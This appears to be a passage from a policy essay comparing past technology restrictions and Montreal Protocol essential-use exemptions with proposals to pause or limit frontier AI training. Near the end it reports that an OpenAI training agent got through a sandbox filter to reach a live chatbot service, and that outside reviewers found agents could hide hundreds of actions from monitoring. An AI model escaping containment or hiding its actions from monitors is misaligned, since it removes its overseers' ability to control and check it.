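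|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction gave way** | | | | |
| Leaded petrol | Fairly strong | Alcohol, in larger amounts | Workers, then everyone | No |
| Hydrogen bomb | Very strong | Atomic bombs, but disputed | Everyone | Yes, in Truman's view |
| Asbestos | Strong for a few uses | Good for most uses | Mostly workers | No |
| Nuclear power in 2022 | Strong and sudden | Coal, imported gas, saving energy | People near reactors | No |
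| **Restriction held** | | | | |
| Biological weapons | Weak | Nuclear weapons | Enemy civilians, perhaps others | No |
| Supersonic airliner | Moderate | Ordinary jets | People under flight paths, taxpayers | No |
| GM food in Europe | Weak | Ordinary crops | Shoppers, as they saw it | No |
| Shale gas in England | Strong for gas, weak for fracking | Imported gas, wind power | People near wells | No |

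People generally saw less need for the technology where the restriction held. Shale gas fits this pattern if we distinguish the need for gas from the need for fracking. Many American voters seem to make a similar distinction about AI.

Every technology had some substitute, so the existence of one does not clearly separate the technologies that were restricted from those that weren't. Whether the people in charge trusted the substitute mattered more. In 1949, Truman's scientific advisers thought atomic bombs were enough without the hydrogen bomb, but Truman did not. In 1969, almost everyone around Nixon thought nuclear weapons were enough without biological weapons.

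Restrictions also seem to have lasted better when the people at risk knew who they were. Residents near a Lancashire well could see the drilling rig and write to their member of Parliament. Lead from petrol harmed children all over the country a little at a time, so parents could not tell which children it had harmed. The danger from a frontier model is more like lead in this respect, while a data centre is more like the well because its neighbours know they live near it. Biological weapons are an exception, since the people most at risk were foreigners.

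As the last column shows, none of the four successful restrictions needed a rival to agree, which is the biggest obstacle to applying these cases to AI. Nixon could act alone because he thought the Soviet response would not matter much, and the United States risked only losing customers to Concorde. So none of the four shows that a government will give up a technology it believes to be decisive while a rival carries on. Of the eight cases, only the hydrogen bomb tests this directly, and the government went ahead with it.

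None of these restrictions initially required passing a new law over strong opposition. Nixon gave an order, Congress withheld money, European governments withheld approval, and British ministers withheld permission to drill. In each case, the technology's supporters needed the agreement of someone who could refuse. American AI developers mostly do not need such agreement, so even a weaker claim of need than those made for these technologies could be enough to stop a bill.

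### Why eight cases cannot give a rate

The four restrictions that gave way and the four that held don't show how often claims of need succeed, because someone who chooses cases after learning how they ended can produce any proportion. Suppose claims of need had succeeded in 180 of 200 such disputes over the last century. A historian could still pick four famous successes and four famous failures, which would make the record look even. Adding ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments phased out by treaty, would make restriction look more successful but give no information about the other disputes.

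Selection bias affects more than the number of known cases. The best-known disputes are those in which both sides fought hard and left records. If an official quietly dropped a proposed restriction after one telephone call from a manufacturer who said the product was needed, historians may never hear of it. Hindsight also affects which cases are remembered. Leaded petrol is famous because it turned out so badly, and the supersonic transport because its supporters' predictions look foolish now. A restriction that deprived people of something valuable may leave historians nothing to write about, because nobody knows what the technology would have become.

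To estimate how often countries restrict technologies despite claims of need, researchers would have to choose a country and period, then list every serious proposal to restrict a technology before looking at the outcomes. For each proposal, they would then record who claimed that society needed the technology, how good the substitutes were, and what happened. They would also need a rule for what counts as a serious proposal, which would be hard to apply to ideas that were dropped early.

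The comparisons within cases are more useful than the count because they hold more things constant. Nixon's advisers judged germ weapons and nerve gas in the same review, and Europeans judged GM medicine and GM food in the same survey. But these pairs also come from well-known disputes, and a technology that seemed just as unnecessary could have gone ahead in others.

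## Testing claims of need and exempting essential uses

A government can ban most uses of a technology but make an essential-use exemption for those that are necessary and have no acceptable substitute. Anyone who says society can't manage without the technology must then name the use and show that nothing else would do. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

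### Fire extinguishers and inhalers

The treaty's members agreed on the test in November 1992. Under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society". It must also have no feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment.

Producers may make more of the chemical for an essential use only if users have first taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are too small or too poor in quality. Governments nominate uses months ahead, and an expert panel reviews them. In later reports, the panel considers which earlier exemptions should end.

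The members used the rule about stocks to decide an early case about halons, gases that put out fires without ruining equipment. Airliners and tanks relied on halons, and rich countries were due to stop making them at the start of 1994. Aircraft kept their fire extinguishers, which few people doubted they needed, but the members allowed no new halon production for that year because substitutes existed for most uses and recycled halon could supply the rest.

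Asthma inhalers got an exemption from the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which they used to propel the drug, because any new propellant had to go through years of medical testing. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes in 1996, the year American regulators approved the first CFC-free inhaler for albuterol, a common asthma drug. The regulators still let companies sell CFC albuterol inhalers until the end of 2008. They first wanted at least two substitutes on the market, enough supply for everyone, and evidence from ordinary use that the substitutes served patients well.

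A substitute that satisfies a regulator can still be too expensive for some of the people who need it. The old inhalers had cheap generic versions, while patents protected the new ones. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that insured Americans paid an average of $13.60 for an albuterol inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the ban. Adults used slightly fewer inhalers, though the researchers found no rise in hospital visits for asthma.

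### Peppers, strawberries and ham

The members wrote a looser test for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill worms, weeds and fungi, and that mills use against insects. Rich countries were due to give it up in 2005. Under rules agreed in 1997, a government could call a use "critical" if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no feasible substitute suited to their circumstances. Nobody had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society.

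Chemical companies said they could not foresee effective substitutes for every use of methyl bromide in the near term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. Governments accepted many such claims. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported exemptions of more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, with others added later. For 2006, governments agreed to exempt more than 11,700 tonnes, and another 3,000 provisionally.

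Some exemptions were small. UNEP's *Annex II* lists 180 kilograms for Belgian chicory. In July 2005 the United States received about 437 tonnes for peppers and 41 tonnes for dry-cured ham, according to UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005). A ham producer with no other way to kill mites had a real problem, but the use would probably have failed the 1992 test because society can function without dry-cured ham.

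The United States received by far the most. The table shows roughly how much members approved for it in selected years, and what share of its 1991 use that was.

| Year | Tonnes | Share of 1991 use |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

The first row reflects badly on the treaty. In 2004, the year before the ban, the United States could make or import 30% of its 1991 amount. Its exemption for the first year of the ban was larger than that, although part of it had to come from stocks. After that, the exemptions shrank every year. By 2025 only one country still had one, according to UNEP. Growers switched to other fumigants, some of them also toxic, and covered fields with better plastic sheeting so that less gas escaped.

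Regular review probably helped. American users had to apply every year, and each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. By contrast, the treaty never capped the use of methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods, and that use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. The comparison is imperfect because importing countries often insist on the gas, which makes it harder to replace. But it suggests that an exemption is more likely to shrink when its users have to keep justifying it.

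### South Africa's return to DDT

Sometimes a claimed need turns out to be real. In 1996 South Africa stopped spraying the insecticide DDT inside houses to control malaria, and switched to newer insecticides called pyrethroids. DDT lasts for years in soil and body fat, and researchers had found it in breast milk. Recorded malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. A mosquito species that DDT had driven out of the country decades earlier had come back, and pyrethroids no longer killed it.

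The South African government brought DDT back in 2000, and malaria cases in KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-hit province, fell by about 90% within two years. The drop wasn't all due to DDT, because the province also replaced a malaria drug that had stopped working, and spraying began across the border in Mozambique. Although heavy rain had also contributed to the earlier rise in cases, DDT's substitute had clearly failed.

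On the evidence available in 1996, a regulator using the Montreal test might well have refused DDT an exemption. A fair test can therefore lead to a decision that later proves wrong, and a government needs a quick way to reverse it. South Africa could quickly resume using DDT because other countries still made it and South African workers knew how to spray it. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts DDT worldwide, permits it for controlling disease where no safe, effective and affordable substitute is locally available. The convention's members review the need for DDT at least every three years.

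A government that lifted a ban on training AI models would wait longer for relief, because companies would need months to train a new model and more time to test it.

### How often the warnings were right

No one has counted how often claims of need prove true, but researchers have checked two related kinds of prediction. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules, most of them American. The predictions were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The rest were about right or could not be classified.

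Overestimates of what past rules would cost are weaker evidence than they seem against people who warn that a restriction will be ruinous. Most of the predictions came from regulators, not industry. The predicted total was often too high because the rule achieved less than expected, for instance when fewer companies complied. If a rule is expected to cut pollution by 100 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne but cuts only 60, its cost falls from $100,000 to $60,000, and its benefit falls too. For rules from the main American environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high. Unexpected inventions did make some rules cheaper, especially those that let companies choose how to comply.

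Harrington and colleagues also counted only the direct costs of complying. The main loss from an AI pause would be cures and growth that came later or not at all, and their method would count none of that.

The other check concerns warnings of danger. For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged only four to be cases of needless regulation: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, limits on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease. In many of the others the danger was real or still in dispute, and in some no government had acted on the alarm.

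The four false alarms in 88 cases, less than 5%, can't be read as the error rate of precautionary regulation, because the cases came from critics' lists and not from a random sample of restrictions. A danger still in dispute may prove imaginary, so it can't count as a correct warning. A restriction can also be a mistake when the danger is real but the substitute is worse. Germany's nuclear closures may be an example, and they would not count as a false alarm under this definition. Neither review gives a government much reason to dismiss a claim of need without examining it.

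### Four uses of AI put to the test

Suppose several governments ban training any AI model above a set amount of computing power, but grant exemptions under the Montreal test. No such rule exists, so the rulings below only illustrate how the test could work. Here, the test restricts new large training runs and treats the models that companies have already trained as the existing stock.

| Use | Is it necessary? | Would something else do? | Possible ruling |
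|---|---|---|---|
| Care-home assistant | Yes, if staff are short | Existing models, for most tasks | No new training run |
| Software defence | Yes | Existing models, until attackers have better ones | Early access for defenders, frequent review |
| Drug discovery | Yes, for some diseases | Partly: existing and specialised models | Allow narrow training |
| More capable general model | Unclear | Depends on the use | Refuse until someone names one |

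A care home needs its AI assistant to write up notes and plan shifts, but it can keep using an existing model, just as aircraft can keep using existing stocks of halon. Unlike halon, a model does not run out with use. Someone must still judge whether the existing model is good enough. If a new model would notice signs of a stroke that the old one misses, the home's manager could reasonably say that the old model is not an adequate substitute.

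People who defend software against attacks have a better case for an exemption, but not necessarily for more training. In September 2026, while OpenAI's frontier training was stopped, the company's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Reuters reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Existing models can therefore still find serious flaws, and the most urgent step may be to give more defenders access to those models. The ruling would change if attackers obtained stronger models from a country outside the agreement. An expert panel would have to judge how likely that was, probably from secret intelligence.

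Drug discovery is a harder case. A company could train a model only on proteins and chemical reactions, and a rule could permit that while forbidding a general model of the same size. But researchers also use general models to read papers, plan experiments and write code, and a narrow model can't do all of that. Testing a drug on people also takes up most of its development time, and a better model might shorten that only a little. Experts could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether a probable gain for future patients makes a training run "necessary" today.

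In an application for a more capable general model, the developer could list medicine, defence and care as uses, but the panel would already have considered each of them separately. The training run might also produce the abilities that worried the governments. The Montreal test requires users to minimise emissions, and for AI the nearest equivalent would be to keep the model away from the public and from AI research. That might limit the danger, but a panel could not tell by how much before the model existed.

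### Designs that lower the cost of a slowdown

A government can also reduce the need for exemptions by choosing a restriction that preserves more of AI's benefits. Peter Barnett's plan would ban training above a threshold of computing power, but it would allow small training runs, training for narrow, safe purposes, and the continued use of safe existing models. All large groups of AI chips would go into monitored data centres, where inspectors from other countries could check how the chips were used.

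Inspectors would have an advantage because training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. But Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep the same models out of reach for two years, governments would have to lower the threshold to a ninth of its original level on the low estimate, or to 1/3,600 on the high one. The plan therefore also restricts research into making AI more capable, which is far harder to inspect than a data centre.

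A pause would be far more disruptive if governments did not trust the monitoring. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, governments might have to switch off the chips and let rivals check that the chips had no power. In that case, the care home would also lose its assistant.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, would remove much less because it applies only to using a new model to build its successors. A hospital could use the model during the wait if the model had passed its safety tests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal and supports it as a first step.

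But the delay would be short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, because companies would keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised to try, delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If each extra day of waiting kept adding as much delay as it does between 14 and 60 days, gaining one year would require waiting about six months after every new AI model.

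These figures come from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland's similar estimates are not an independent check because they come from the same group. Still, they help compare designs. Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train a model would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continued.

A short delay can still be worthwhile. Under the break-even rule for a pause, a 126-day delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.12 percentage points, assuming people would forgo benefits worth a tenth of a year's output for each year of delay. The required reduction is much larger if the delay also leaves later years poorer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that two weeks is far too little to achieve such a reduction,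 and argues for a full stop.

Reciprocal limits address another risk of restricting AI, that of falling behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing medicine and defence against cyberattacks. They also proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising that limit as safety improves. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) quotes their argument that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing out, but notes that they do not explain how anyone would enforce those standards.

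Companies that share a limit on AI training need to measure it the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 200 units. One company cuts the passage into 100 pieces and reports an error of 2 per piece, while the other cuts it into 200 and reports 1. The second model looks twice as good and would reach a fixed limit sooner. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this. But, as Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity would still miss what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers.

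Under a reciprocal limit between countries, each would keep to the limit only while the other did. In the first race game described earlier, a state that cheats gains 6 points a round until the other finds out, and then both race and get −4. If the other state takes three months to discover the cheating, the cheater is worse off after more than four and a half months of racing. Faster detection shortens that time. The arrangement fails if three months of cheating would produce a lead that nobody could reverse.

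Lifland wants the United States to stop research on more capable AI before negotiating with China, to show that it is serious. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. That limits the loss from a failed attempt, although waiting would use up part of the lead.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows what a short stop involves. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. On 20 September, it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI ended that training run. About five days later, it paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped them from using tools.

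OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Teams of its agents tried to break out of their closed environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and restarted training on 1 October. It later said that the pause had been a real setback against competitors, 凤凰网 reports. This is believable because its American rivals kept working and may be only weeks behind or ahead. A stop of about six days matters more against them than against Chinese companies that are months behind.

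The pause was fairly easy to end because OpenAI knew it had to close a hole in a network and then check for others. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model far more capable than people would stay under control, so a pause to solve that problem would have no obvious end date. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

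OpenAI told Condon that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. A company that builds such pauses into its schedule should find each one less disruptive.

### Growing exemptions and shifting progress

Critics of exemptions expect them to grow until the rule restricts very little. The history of methyl bromide partly supports them, since the first exemptions allowed more than the previous year's limit, but those exemptions later almost disappeared. Exemptions for AI may be harder to contain. A tonne of gas approved for peppers can fumigate only so many fields, while a general model trained under a medical exemption could do almost any other work, and its owner could copy it. A government could require the owner to keep it for medicine, but would then have to monitor its use as well as its training. Military use could create an even larger loophole because, as Barnett notes, governments may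 not want anyone to track the chips in secret military data centres.

Another objection is that society may need the general model itself. Recycled halon puts out a fire as well as new halon does, but last year's model may be unable to do what next year's could. The Montreal test also considers one named use at a time, which suits a chemical with few uses but undervalues a technology whose best uses nobody has thought of. If a panel in 1880 had asked which uses of electricity were essential, applicants would have mentioned lamps and telegraphs, not X-rays or refrigerators. This is a good reason not to make the test permanent for general AI, but a weaker reason not to use it for a year or two, since the unknown uses would only be delayed unless a rival developed them first.

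A restriction may also move progress elsewhere. After rich countries stopped making CFCs, smugglers brought them in from countries that could still make them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could trace it because the gas shows up in air samples, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. Barnett warns that AI researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections. Companies might also put more effort into running existing models for longer, which can make them more capable without new training.

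The Montreal Protocol made staying out less attractive by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not join. Governments could try similar trade restrictions on advanced AI chips, because a small number of factories make nearly all of them. The restrictions would work best against countries that buy their chips abroad, and less well against China, which is trying to make its own.
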